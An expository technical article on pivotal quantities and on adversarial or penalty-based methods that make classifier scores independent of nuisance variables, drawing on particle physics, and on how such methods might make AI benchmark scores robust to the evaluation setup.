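Suppose an evaluator runs one model five times in the same setup and gets scores of 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66. She wants to know the model's long-run average $\mu$ in that setup, and she does not know the spread $\sigma$ of the noise between runs. If the noise is normal, each score is $X_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable. The sample mean is then $\bar X = \mu + \sigma \bar Z$ and the sample standard deviation is $S = \sigma S_Z$, where $\bar Z$ and $S_Z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $Z_i$. The t statistic divides the error of the mean by its estimated size:

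$$T = \frac{\bar X - \mu}{S/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sigma \bar Z}{\sigma S_Z/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar Z}{S_Z}.$$

The unknown $\sigma$ and $\mu$ both cancel, so the distribution of $T$ doesn't depend on either. With five runs, $T$ lies between −2.78 and 2.78 in 95% of cases. Here $\bar X$ is 62 and $S/\sqrt n$ is 1.41, so $T$ is within those limits for every $\mu$ between 58.1 and 65.9, which is the 95% confidence interval.

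Dividing by $\sigma$ instead of $S$ also gives a pivot, but UW-Madison calls it the wrong one here because it yields an interval for $\mu$ only if $\sigma$ is known. If the evaluator substitutes $S$ for $\sigma$ and keeps the normal limits of ±1.96, an interval from five runs will contain $\mu$ only about 88% of the time. The t statistic requires the shape of the noise to be known. The spread cancels for any shape, but the limits of ±2.78 are correct only for normal noise.

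### The looser sense in machine learning

Louppe and colleagues call a network's output $f(X)$ pivotal if

$$p(f(X) = s \mid z) = p(f(X) = s \mid z')$$

for every output $s$ and every pair of nuisance values $z$ and $z'$. Unlike $T$, this output comes from the data alone. Only the nuisance variable has to drop out of its distribution, which should still change with the quantity of interest. A benchmark score of this kind would have the same distribution in every setup, but a different one for strong models than for weak ones.

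The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Similar statistic* describes a closer match from classical statistics, a statistic whose distribution is fixed as long as some hypothesis holds, even if that hypothesis leaves other parameters open. For example, if we set $\mu$ to 60 in the formula for $T$, we can compute the result from the data, and its distribution is the same for every $\sigma$ as long as the true average is 60. One version of Louppe and colleagues' condition works the same way, requiring the output to have the same distribution among background events for every nuisance value.

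To a classical statistician, the nuisance parameter $\sigma$ is a constant, and the pivot has the same distribution for every value of $\sigma$. Louppe and colleagues instead treat the nuisance variable $Z$ as random, with a prior distribution, so "pivotal" means that $f(X)$ and $Z$ are independent. When the independence is exact, any prior that covers all the values gives the same condition. When it is only approximate, $f(X)$ can depend strongly on whether $Z$ takes a rare value even though the overall dependence is small. Suppose one scaffold accounts for 1% of the runs, and the score reveals with certainty whether a run used it but nothing else about the setup. The mutual information is only 0.08 bits, although invariance fails completely for that scaffold. *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* (Assheton, 2026) trains networks to find pivots in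 simulated data and similarly warns that training can produce severe failures at improbable parameter values in exchange for improvements elsewhere.

### Two models in the same setup

A benchmark score has a simple pivot if ability and setup add up. Let model $m$ in setup $s$ score

$$S_{ms} = \theta_m + \gamma_s + \varepsilon_{ms},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\gamma_s$ is the effect of the setup and $\varepsilon_{ms}$ is noise. If models A and B run in the same setup, the difference between their scores is

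$$D_s = S_{As} - S_{Bs} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \varepsilon_{As} - \varepsilon_{Bs}.$$

The setup effect has cancelled. If the noise has the same distribution in every setup, so does $D_s$, and nobody can work out the setup from the difference. Here are invented scores from five setups:

| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Setup 4 | Setup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 65 | 58 | 70 | 55 |
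| Model B | 69 | 60 | 56 | 66 | 49 |
| Difference | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Model A's scores vary by 17 points, but the differences between A and B stay close to their average of 4. A t statistic computed from the five differences gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 6.0 for $\theta_A - \theta_B$ and doesn't require estimating the setup effects.

*Ancillary Statistics* (Pati, 2016) gives the general rule behind this cancellation. If adding the same constant to every observation leaves a function unchanged, then a parameter that shifts all the data cannot affect the function's distribution. A similar rule covers parameters that stretch the data. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 45 in one setup and 50, 45 and 37.5 in another, which halves every gap. Subtracting each setup's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives each model the same value in both setups. But all these quantities are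 relative, so they can support a ranking but not an absolute score.

Now add a model-setup interaction $\delta_{ms}$ to each score. The difference becomes

$$D_s = \theta_A - \theta_B + (\delta_{As} - \delta_{Bs}) + \varepsilon_{As} - \varepsilon_{Bs},$$

and the term in parentheses depends on the setup. In the invented table of two models and two scaffolds in the previous section, A leads by 12 points in one scaffold and trails by 8 in the other, so the difference reveals the scaffold. The t interval survives in a weaker sense. If the evaluator draws her setups at random from some population and the interactions are normal, they act as extra noise, and the interval covers the average difference over that population. It says little about the difference in any particular setup.

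Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Bulut's statistical model of coding runs adds the effects of model and scaffold in logits. Two models one logit apart could score 50% and 73% in a hard setup, and 90% and 96% in an easy one. The lead shrinks from 23 points to 6 even though the effects are additive in logits. A difference in percentage points would therefore not be a pivot here.

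### Ancillary statistics and similar tests

*Ancillary Statistics* (Ghosh, Reid and Fraser, 2010) defines an *ancillary statistic* as a function of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameters in the model. Those parameters include the quantity of interest, so an ancillary statistic alone tells us nothing about it. It can still help us interpret other data. In one of Pati's examples, the observations are spread evenly between $\theta$ and $\theta + 1$. The gap between the smallest and largest observations has the same distribution for every $\theta$, but the data confine $\theta$ to an interval of width 0.1 when the gap is 0.9, and of width 0.8 when it is 0.2.

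The setup itself is ancillary if an evaluator picks it at random, because her choice then has nothing to do with the model's ability. But a score of 60 is evidence of greater ability if she drew a setup in which most models do badly. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for conditioning on ancillary statistics, which means interpreting the data in light of the ancillary value that occurred. His principle favors reading a benchmark score together with its setup over training the score to ignore the setup. The argument is weaker for public leaderboards, where developers often choose their own setups and the choice may be related to the model's ability.

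Nikulin, in *Similar test*, defines a *similar test* as one that has the same probability of rejecting the null hypothesis in every case that the hypothesis covers. The t test is similar because it rejects a true value of $\mu$ 5% of the time for every $\sigma$. But a test can be similar even if its score is not pivotal, since only one probability has to stay fixed. Suppose an evaluator certifies every model that scores above 58.2. A model that does not deserve to pass averages 50 in one setup, with a standard deviation of 5, and 41.8 in another, with a standard deviation of 10. If its scores are normal, it passes by luck 5% of the time in both setups, even though its average score differs by about eight points between them.

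### Approximate pivots

Many problems have no exact pivot, so statisticians use a quantity whose distribution depends only slightly on the nuisance parameter. The best known is the *profile likelihood ratio*. For each candidate value of the quantity of interest, they choose the nuisance value that fits the data best and compare this fit with the best fit overall. As the sample grows, the distribution of minus twice the logarithm of the ratio approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

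In small samples the approximation can be poor. Assheton tested it on a correlation problem with 20 to 100 observations, using 1,000 combinations of sample size and parameter values. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected true hypotheses too often, and its error rate varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, about 25 times what chance in the simulation would produce. The quality of the approximation also depends on the choice of quantity. *Pivotal quantities based on profile log-likelihoods*, a set of course notes, lists three that are approximately standard normal, but adds that one is seldom used because the approximation seems poor in many settings.

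Learned pivots are also usually approximate. According to Duarte and colleagues, training against an adversary typically reduces the dependence on the nuisance parameters without eliminating it, so physicists still have to work out how the remaining uncertainty affects their results.

### Worst-case scores and averages

An evaluator can also run a model in many setups and report a single summary. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports two such summaries for ten models that choose one option from a list. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy over different orders of the options, and worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in every order. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the models' worst-case accuracy was between 36% and 87% of their average accuracy.

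If an evaluator tests every order, average and worst-case accuracy don't depend on the choice of order, but individual answers still depend on the order. One model might answer every question correctly in half of the orders, while another answers only the same half of the questions correctly in every order. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but their worst-case accuracies are 0% and 50%. *Maya a1* (2026) therefore reports how often answers change alongside average accuracy.

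A worst-case score cannot rise as the evaluator adds setups, and neither can the share of answers that stay correct across all setups, which Parupudi measured with 26. One model in the study by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's Decisions API, kept 98% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44% with 151. Part of that drop may occur because the test uses as many orders as there are options.

Training on a mixture of setups does not make a score pivotal either. Louppe and colleagues note that a classifier trained on data from several nuisance values performs better over the mixture, but that there is no reason to expect its output to be independent of the nuisance value. Similarly, Liu and colleagues trained a model for several rounds, randomly reordering each question's options in every round, and found that this had little effect on the model's sensitivity to option order.

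### Averaging over every order of the options

Averaging a model's probabilities over every option order removes the effect of order exactly, with no training. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. If the evaluator uses only one order, her choice of order decides whether the model gets the question right. If she uses both and averages, the right option gets 0.55, so the model gets the question right. A colleague who starts from the reversed list gets the same two numbers and therefore the same average.

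With $K$ options there are $K! = K \times (K-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders, and the averaged probability of option $a$ for question $x$ is

$$\bar p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\pi} p(a \mid x, \pi),$$

where $\pi$ runs over all of them. Shuffling the list beforehand only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the result is identical however biased the model is. The price is the number of calls: 24 for four options, 720 for six and more than 3.6 million for ten.

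Evaluators therefore often average over the $K$ rotations of the list, which put every option in every position once. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that this average can depend on which order is rotated. With three options, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while the rotations of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, an evaluator who rotates ABC gets 0.7 and one who rotates ACB gets 0.3. The average over all six orders is 0.5. Because the probability is the same within each group, an evaluator who checks for order effects with the same rotations will find none.

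Real models show a milder version of this. For Qwen3.8-27B on questions with six options, Yuan and Yuan measured how much of the variance due to order remained after averaging:

| Orders averaged | Share of order variance left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 6 chosen at random | 16.6% |
| 6 rotations | 13.5% |
| 6 in a Williams design | 5.2% |
| All 720 | 0% |

A Williams design also places every option in every position once, but it includes the reverse of each order and puts every pair of options side by side equally often. Even with this design, the averaged answer to about one question in ten changed with the starting order.

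Averaging also changes what the score measures. Qwen3.8-27B answered 64.0% of the questions correctly with one order and 69.6% after averaging over the Williams design. The second figure is the accuracy of a system that reads each question six times. To measure the accuracy of a single reading, an evaluator can instead mark the answer in each order separately and average the marks.

Changing the model can also guarantee invariance. Liu and colleagues tested *tree attention*, which prevents the model from reading one option while it processes another and gives all the options the same position. The answer therefore cannot depend on the options' order, and one call is enough. Applied to an existing model without retraining, tree attention lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the resulting score measures the modified model rather than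 the original.

Exact averaging works for option orders because they form a complete, finite list, and rearranging the options in any listed order gives another order on the list. No order changes the meaning of the question, so equal weights are a natural choice, and an answer in one order translates directly into any other. The same holds for similar relabellings, such as swapping the letters attached to the options.

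There is no complete list of scaffolds, so if an evaluator averages a model's scores over ten of them, an eleventh could change the result. The scaffolds also aren't symmetric in a way that would suggest equal weights, since they differ in their tools, their cost and the number of people who use them. She would also have to run every new model in all ten. If a developer publishes only one score from one scaffold, she can't average published scores across scaffolds.

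### Pivots that carry no information

A rule that gives every model 50 points is a perfect pivot in the machine-learning sense, but scores that vary can be just as uninformative. If an evaluator runs the same model twice in the same setup and subtracts one score from the other, the ability and the setup effect cancel, leaving only noise. Likewise, a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time is a "similar test" in the statistical sense, because its rejection rate doesn't depend on the nuisance parameters.

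Assheton also notes that finding a trained pivot does not guarantee that it contains any information about the quantity of interest. The loss for Assheton's networks has no term that rewards such information. The method relies instead on having exactly as many summary numbers from the data as unknown parameters, so that once the nuisance parameters account for all but one direction, the remaining direction should carry the information of interest. Assheton warns that with more summary numbers than parameters, a network may settle on a pivot that contains no information about the quantity of interest. The records of a benchmark run contain thousands of answers, so a trained benchmark score could not rely on the two counts being equal.

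## How an adversary enforces a pivot

Algebra yields a pivot only when the formula for the data is simple enough for the nuisance parameter to cancel. A physicist with a simulator has no such formula but can generate as many examples as needed and record the nuisance parameter's value for each. Louppe and colleagues use these records to train a second network, the *adversary*, to predict the nuisance parameter from the classifier's output. They train the classifier both to be accurate and to make the adversary's predictions as poor as possible. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for producing realistic artificial data, in which one network generates examples and another learns to tell them from real ones.

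### The objective

The classifier $f$ turns the data $x$ into a score $s = f(x)$. The adversary $r$ receives only this score and outputs a probability $r(z \mid s)$ for each nuisance value $z$. The adversary is an ordinary classifier if the nuisance variable has a few separate values. For a continuous variable, like the energy scale, it outputs a probability curve. Louppe and colleagues build this curve from several bell curves whose centres, widths and weights the adversary supplies. This lets the method handle a continuous range of nuisance values, while most earlier methods could only compare two groups of data.

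Let $\phi$ stand for the classifier's adjustable numbers and $\psi$ for the adversary's. Both networks have a cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training examples:

$$L_f(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\right], \qquad L_r(\phi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log r_\psi(z \mid f_\phi(x))\right].$$

The adversary's loss depends on $\phi$ as well as $\psi$ because the classifier produces the adversary's input. The *value function* combines the two losses,

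$$V_\lambda(\phi,\psi) = L_f(\phi) - \lambda L_r(\phi,\psi),$$

and training looks for the pair

$$\hat\phi, \hat\psi = \arg\min_\phi \max_\psi V_\lambda(\phi,\psi).$$

Because of the minus sign, maximizing over $\psi$ makes the adversary's loss as small as possible. Minimizing over $\phi$ makes the classifier's loss small and the adversary's loss large. The invariance strength $\lambda$ sets how much weight the adversary's loss gets relative to the classifier's.

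Suppose the nuisance variable is a fair coin, so an adversary with no information about it has a loss of 1 bit. The first of two classifiers has a loss of 0.40 bits, and the best adversary against it has a loss of 0.72. The second has a loss of 0.45, and its best adversary has a loss of 0.98. Training minimizes the classifier's loss minus $\lambda$ times the adversary's. With $\lambda = 1$ the results are −0.32 and −0.53, so training favors the second classifier, which is less accurate but whose score carries almost no information about the coin. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 0.328 and 0.352, so training favors the first. The switch happens at a $\lambda$ of about 0.19, but that number depends on these particular losses. We therefore can't tell which of two studies enforced invariance more strongly from the fact that one used a $\lambda$ of 10 and the other used 100.

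### The alternating updates

Louppe and colleagues train the two networks in turn, starting from a classifier that they have already trained in the ordinary way. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples, run them through the classifier, and pair each score with its nuisance value.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and take one gradient step that lowers the adversary's loss.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the adversary has had $K$ updates.
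4. Draw a new batch, hold the adversary fixed, and take one gradient step that lowers $L_f - \lambda L_r$ by changing the classifier.

Step 4 uses the adversary to calculate how a small change in each score would affect the adversary's predictions. If raising one of the classifier's weights lowers the classification loss at a rate of 3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 2, the combined objective changes at a rate of $-3 + 2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, this rate is negative, so the update raises the weight. With $\lambda = 2$, it is positive, so the update lowers the weight even though this increases the classification loss.

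A common way to update the classifier and the adversary in a single pass is to put a *gradient reversal layer* between them, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer passes the score to the adversary unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradients of the adversary's loss by $-\lambda$ before they reach the classifier. The gradients for the adversary's own parameters don't pass through the layer, so an ordinary training step adjusts the adversary to reduce its loss while pushing the classifier to increase that loss.

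Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give a slightly different version. In the notation used here, with step size $\eta$, its updates are

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial \phi} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial \phi}\right), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\lambda\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial \psi}.$$

Here $\lambda$ also scales the adversary's step, so a small value both weakens the pressure on the classifier and slows the adversary's learning. Either version gives the adversary one update for each classifier update, whereas the alternating scheme can give it many. Unlike the physicists, Ganin and colleagues wanted a classifier trained on labelled examples from one source, such as film reviews, to work on unlabelled examples from another, such as book reviews. So they attached the adversary to the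 network's internal representation and had it predict which source an example came from.

### Why the best solution is a pivot

Louppe and colleagues prove that if the value function reaches a certain lowest value, the classifier is both as accurate as possible and pivotal. The proof takes $\lambda = 1$ and begins by holding the classifier fixed. Among examples with score $s$, let $p(z \mid s)$ be the true probabilities of the nuisance values. The adversary's average loss on these examples is

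$$-\sum_z p(z \mid s)\log r(z \mid s) = H(Z \mid S=s) + \sum_z p(z \mid s)\log\frac{p(z \mid s)}{r(z \mid s)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best adversary therefore outputs the true probabilities, and its loss, averaged over all scores, is the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid S)$. For a continuous nuisance variable, the sums become integrals and the argument is the same.

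Now put this best adversary into the value function, which leaves a function of the classifier alone:

$$V(\phi) = L_f(\phi) - H(Z \mid S).$$

Each term has a limit. By the same reasoning as for the adversary, no classifier can have a loss below $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the data. And the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid S)$ never exceeds $H(Z)$. Hence

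$$V(\phi) \ge H(Y \mid X) - H(Z).$$

A classifier can reach this floor only if both terms are at their limits. Its loss is then $H(Y \mid X)$, so it is an optimal classifier. The conditional entropy equals $H(Z)$, which happens only when the score and the nuisance variable are independent, so the classifier is also a pivot. The same argument holds for any $\lambda > 0$, with the floor at $H(Y \mid X) - \lambda H(Z)$.

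The proof assumes that both networks are flexible enough to represent the best solutions, and that the adversary is optimal for whatever classifier it faces. A weaker adversary can have a high loss even when the score still depends on the nuisance variable. The result also requires that some classifier be both optimal and pivotal. One would exist if, for example, each collision came with two measurements, only one of which shifted with the calibration, and the other contained all the information in the data about the label. More often, the nuisance variable affects the features that separate the classes. The floor is then unreachable, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

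"Optimal" here means optimal without knowing the nuisance value. A classifier given the true value as an extra input could do better, and physicists use such classifiers when they model the nuisance variable instead of removing it.

The theorem describes the solution but doesn't show that training reaches it. Louppe and colleagues expect the alternating updates to converge if the adversary reaches its optimum before each small classifier step. They note that nobody has proved convergence when the adversary takes a finite number of steps, as it must in any real training run.

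### Two overlapping clouds of points

The paper's first experiment uses points in a plane. Background points cluster around $(0, 0)$, and signal points cluster around $(1, 1+z)$, where the nuisance variable $z$ follows a standard normal distribution. Changing $z$ moves the signal cloud only vertically and does not affect the background. The second coordinate is therefore useful for classification but sensitive to $z$, while the first is unaffected by $z$ but less useful on its own.

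A hand-made rule that classifies a point as signal when the sum of its coordinates exceeds 1.06 correctly rejects 86% of the background. It accepts 75% of the signal when $z = 0$, but 48% when $z = -1$ and 91% when $z = 1$. Another hand-made rule, which uses only the first coordinate with a threshold of 0.5, correctly classifies 69% of each class whatever $z$ is.

A network trained without an adversary behaved more like the rule based on the sum, and the distribution of its scores changed visibly with $z$. After adversarial training, the distributions for $z = -1$, 0 and 1 were almost identical. The boundary between the two classes became nearly vertical, which means the network relied mostly on the first coordinate.

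Early in training, the classifier's loss rose because the updates that increased the adversary's loss also made the classifier less accurate. Later, the classifier regained some accuracy while the adversary's loss approached 1.419, the entropy of a standard normal variable in natural-logarithm units. The combined objective stayed above its theoretical lower bound, as expected when an informative coordinate also depends on the nuisance variable.

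### W-jets and the choice of λ

If accuracy and independence conflict, neither loss determines which $\lambda$ to use, so Louppe and colleagues choose it by how well the resulting classifier serves the experiment as a whole. Their example is the search for a heavy new particle that decays into W bosons. A fast W boson produces a single narrow spray of particles, called a W-jet, and the classifier has to distinguish W-jets from the far more common ordinary jets. The nuisance variable is *pileup*, the debris of other simultaneous proton collisions. They used an extreme case with two values, no pileup or an average of 50 extra collisions.

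In this search, the aim is to detect a real excess of W-jets as clearly as possible. A simple approximation from Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, shows why the most accurate classifier may not be the best for this. If $S$ signal events and $B$ background events pass the selection, and the expected background is uncertain by $\sigma$, the significance of the signal is about

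$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{B + \sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose an accurate classifier lets through 50 signal and 100 background events, but pileup makes the background uncertain by 20%, or 20 events. The significance is 2.2. A less accurate classifier lets through 50 signal and 150 background events, with an uncertainty of only 5%, or 7.5 events. Its significance is 3.5, despite the extra background.

Louppe and colleagues used a more careful measure of this kind, the approximate median significance. They trained on 150,000 simulated jets and tested on five million, weighted to represent 1,000 ordinary jets and 100 W-jets. Without an adversary, the significance peaked at about 7, whether the classifier had trained on both pileup conditions or only on data without pileup. With $\lambda = 10$ the peak rose to about 7.8. With $\lambda = 500$ it fell, because training gave up too much accuracy for independence.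 These figures are averages over five runs, and the nuisance variable had only two values, both present in the training data.

The adversary in this experiment received only background events. To claim a discovery, a physicist must show that background alone would rarely produce so many events above the threshold, so she must know how many background events to expect there. If pileup changes that number, she could mistake its effect for a new particle. If pileup changes the scores of real W-jets, the search becomes more or less sensitive, but the rate of false discoveries stays the same. Making the signal scores independent of pileup as well would reduce accuracy without protecting against false discoveries.

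### From pileup to jet mass

*Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks* (Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a continuous variable, the mass of a jet. Physicists often search for a new particle as a bump in a smooth distribution of masses, and they estimate the background under the bump from the masses on either side. A classifier that has learned the particle's mass will select background jets near that mass and create a bump even when there is no particle. The detector measures the mass of every jet, whereas the energy scale is an unknown constant, but the same training can make the score independent of the mass.

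The adversary predicted which of ten mass ranges a jet fell into, using only the classifier's score. It had 100 updates before the classifier began to change, and its learning rate was 1,000 times the classifier's. Its loss gave signal events zero weight. With $\lambda = 100$, the classifier's score depended much less on mass than an ordinary network's score did, but some dependence remained. The classifier separated signal from background slightly less well than the ordinary network but gave a considerably higher discovery significance when the background rate was uncertain.

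They also trained a version against the logarithm of the jet's mass divided by its transverse momentum, which is its momentum perpendicular to the beam. The score became independent of that ratio, but the selection distorted the mass distribution much more. Removing the dependence on one variable therefore did little to protect a closely related one. CMS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, has also built an adversarial jet classifier, DeepAK8-MD. According to *New jet tagging techniques at CMS* (2020), the mass distribution stays smooth after selection with this classifier.

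Adversarial training is hard to keep stable. Kasieczka and Shih (2020) note in *DisCo Fever* that the classifier's objective has no lower limit, because the adversary's loss can grow without bound. With two equally likely nuisance values, an adversary that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. If it gives the true value a probability of 0.001, its loss on that example is about 10 bits. A classifier update can therefore lower the objective by making the adversary confidently wrong, for instance by swapping which scores go with which nuisance value. The score still contains as much information about the nuisance value, and the apparent gain disappears once the adversary learns the new pattern.

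To avoid such runaway behaviour, Kasieczka and Shih trained their adversarial classifier in three phases: the classifier alone for 200 passes through the data, the adversary alone for 20, and both together for another 200. In the last phase, they cut the classifier's initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.000003. They found these settings by hand, and adding the adversary more than doubled the number they had to tune.

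### Penalties without an adversary

The adversary's job in the objective is to measure dependence, so a formula that measures dependence directly can replace it. The objective becomes

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_{\text{dep}},$$

where $L_{\text{dep}}$ is small when the score and the nuisance variable are nearly independent. Training then only has to minimize one function. Kasieczka and Shih use *distance correlation*, which compares the distances between pairs of events in score and in mass. It starts from the distance covariance,

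$$\text{dCov}^2(S,Z) = \langle|S-S'||Z-Z'|\rangle + \langle|S-S'|\rangle\langle|Z-Z'|\rangle - 2\langle|S-S'||Z-Z''|\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets are averages and the primes mark independent draws of an event. Dividing by $\text{dCov}(S,S)\,\text{dCov}(Z,Z)$ gives the squared distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Distance correlation can detect dependence that ordinary correlation misses, as in the earlier example where one setup always scores 60 and the other scores 50 or 70. The two setups have equal averages, so the ordinary correlation is zero. But two runs from different setups are always 10 points apart, compared with an average of 7.5 for all pairs of runs. With the setups coded as 0 and 1, the squared distance correlation is 0.45.

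Kasieczka and Shih reconstructed a study by ATLAS, another of the collider's experiments, and found that distance correlation separated W-jets from ordinary jets as well as the adversary did at the same level of independence from mass. Distance correlation added only one setting, $\lambda$, but they needed fairly large batches of 2,048 events to keep the calculation stable.

A *flatness penalty* compares whole distributions instead. Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014), in *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, divide the events into bins $b$ of the variable to remove and compute

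$$L_{\text{dep}} = \int \sum_b q_b\,\bigl(G_b(s) - G(s)\bigr)^2\,ds,$$

where $G_b(s)$ is the share of events in bin $b$ with a score of at most $s$, $G(s)$ is the same share over all bins, and $q_b$ is the fraction of events in the bin. The penalty is zero when every bin has the same distribution of scores. It needs enough events in each bin, but the bins don't have to be in any order, which suits categories such as scaffolds. Physicists had worked on the same problem before: in *uBoost* (2013), Stevens and Williams trained decision trees to accept events at a uniform rate across a chosen variable.

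Reweighting, which physicists call *planing*, is simpler still. The analyst weights the training events so that signal and background have the same mass distribution, and mass alone no longer helps tell them apart. Bradshaw and colleagues found that this performs about as well as an adversary, is easier to use and needs less computation. But Kasieczka and Shih note that it does not guarantee independence, since other features may still link the score to the mass. It also has no $\lambda$ that an analyst could adjust to get more independence.

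Some searches do not need full independence. *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition* (Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues, 2020) points out that a score which rises steadily with mass cannot create a false bump. Its method, MoDe, extends the flatness idea by letting the score depend on mass in a chosen shape, such as a straight line, and penalizing only deviations from that shape. In one example, an easily recognized type of background is concentrated at one end of the mass range. A fully independent classifier has to accept it as often as the difficult type at the other end, while a classifier trained with MoDe can reject more of it.

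Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, compared MoDe with distance correlation for LHCb, an experiment that studies particles containing bottom quarks. The network decides which collisions to keep, and it was rejecting too many long-lived particles. They did not test an adversary. In simulated decays, the share of particles kept fell by these amounts, in percentage points, for each extra picosecond of lifetime beyond four:

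| Training | Two-track selection | Three-track selection |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 2.2 ± 0.3 |
| Distance correlation | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| MoDe | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |

Albrecht and colleagues prefer MoDe. It kept more particles with intermediate lifetimes than distance correlation did, which is a better reason to choose it than the slopes. The differences between the two methods' slopes are smaller than their uncertainties.

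An analyst can also leave the classifier as it is and transform its score. In *Thinking outside the ROCs* (2016), Dolen, Harris and colleagues proposed a simple correction that became known as DDT, for "designing decorrelated taggers". The more general version replaces each score with its percentile among background events of the same mass. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every mass, so the new score is independent of mass for background events, though only approximately with a finite sample. On simulated collider data, Vavřička, Sýkora and Schott (2025), in *A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence*, reduced the distance correlation more than a thousandfold with almost no loss of accuracy, and did better than training with a distance-correlation penalty. Moreno, Nguyen and colleagues compared an adversary, reweighting and DDT in *Interaction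 networks for the identification of boosted $H\to b\overline{b}$ decays* (2019), and found DDT the most robust and the best performing.

To use these transformations, the analyst must know the nuisance value of each new event, whereas methods trained with an adversary or a penalty require nuisance values only during training. The analyst knows a jet's mass because the detector measures it, but she doesn't know the true energy scale. An evaluator who has recorded her setup could transform a benchmark score this way, but a reader couldn't if the score was published without setup details.

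The *Review of Particle Physics* chapter by Duarte and colleagues still presents the adversarial objective as the formal way to train a pivot, and recommends choosing $\lambda$ to suit the classifier's task. It describes the adversary as one way to compute a penalty, and distance correlation as a way to avoid a difficult minimax optimization. It also lists uBoost and DDT among the widely used alternatives, and says MoDe may suffice where full independence is unnecessary.

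Duarte and colleagues also warn that a classifier's loss of sensitivity to a theoretical uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean the uncertainty is small. Physicists sometimes estimate such an uncertainty from the difference between two calculations. Training a classifier to give the same scores under both removes that difference, but both calculations may be wrong in the same way, so the true uncertainty can remain much larger than the estimate.

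## Turning the method into a benchmark score

An evaluator who wants to train a benchmark score against an adversary needs a counterpart for each part of the physics problem.

| In particle physics | In benchmarking |
|---|---|
| One collision, with its sensor readings | One run, with its item results or its transcript |
| The nuisance variable, such as energy scale or pileup | The setup |
| The classifier $f$, which turns readings into a number | The rule that turns results into a score |
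| The adversary, which predicts the nuisance value from that number | A model that predicts the setup from the score |
| The true label, signal or background | The model's ability, which nobody knows |
| The simulator, which supplies labelled examples | Past runs, ideally from a crossed design |

The item results are a list with a one or a zero for each question or task. A transcript is the full record of a run, including every prompt, reply, command and output.

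Most of the table carries over easily. An evaluator has an advantage over a physicist, because she can run the same model on the same items in a second setup, whereas a real collision happens only once. But she has far fewer training examples. Louppe and colleagues trained on 150,000 simulated jets, while the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified that Bulut analysed has 35 runs. Each run contains hundreds of item results, but an adversary that receives only the score gets one example per run.

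A search of research preprints found no benchmark score trained against an adversary that predicts the setup. The search did not cover company websites, so unpublished or commercial examples may exist. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how prompt changes affect scores, concludes that evaluators lack a principled way to tell stable ability from artifacts of prompt design. But researchers have used closely related methods to mark essays and to train the models that grade chatbot replies.

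### A substitute for true ability

Without labels, training could give every model the same score, so the evaluator needs a stand-in for ability. She could use human-checked correctness, later performance in real use, or the model's average score over many setups.

Human checkers can tell whether an answer is right even when a parser has missed it, but they are slow, so many evaluators instead ask several language models to judge each answer and take the majority vote. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, compared such votes with reference labels on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. Judges with similar training can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they judged an answer correctly. Ba and colleagues also built a risk score that needs no true labels. In the half of the items it rated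 safest, the majority was wrong on 6% to 24%. Evaluators could use the score to decide which items to check by hand.

Human checking, even when perfect, only labels whether each answer is correct. If a small token budget cuts off a model's reasoning and the model answers wrongly, a human checker will mark the answer wrong, so the average mark still depends on the budget. Human-checked labels can therefore be used to train a grader, but they don't determine what score a model should get.

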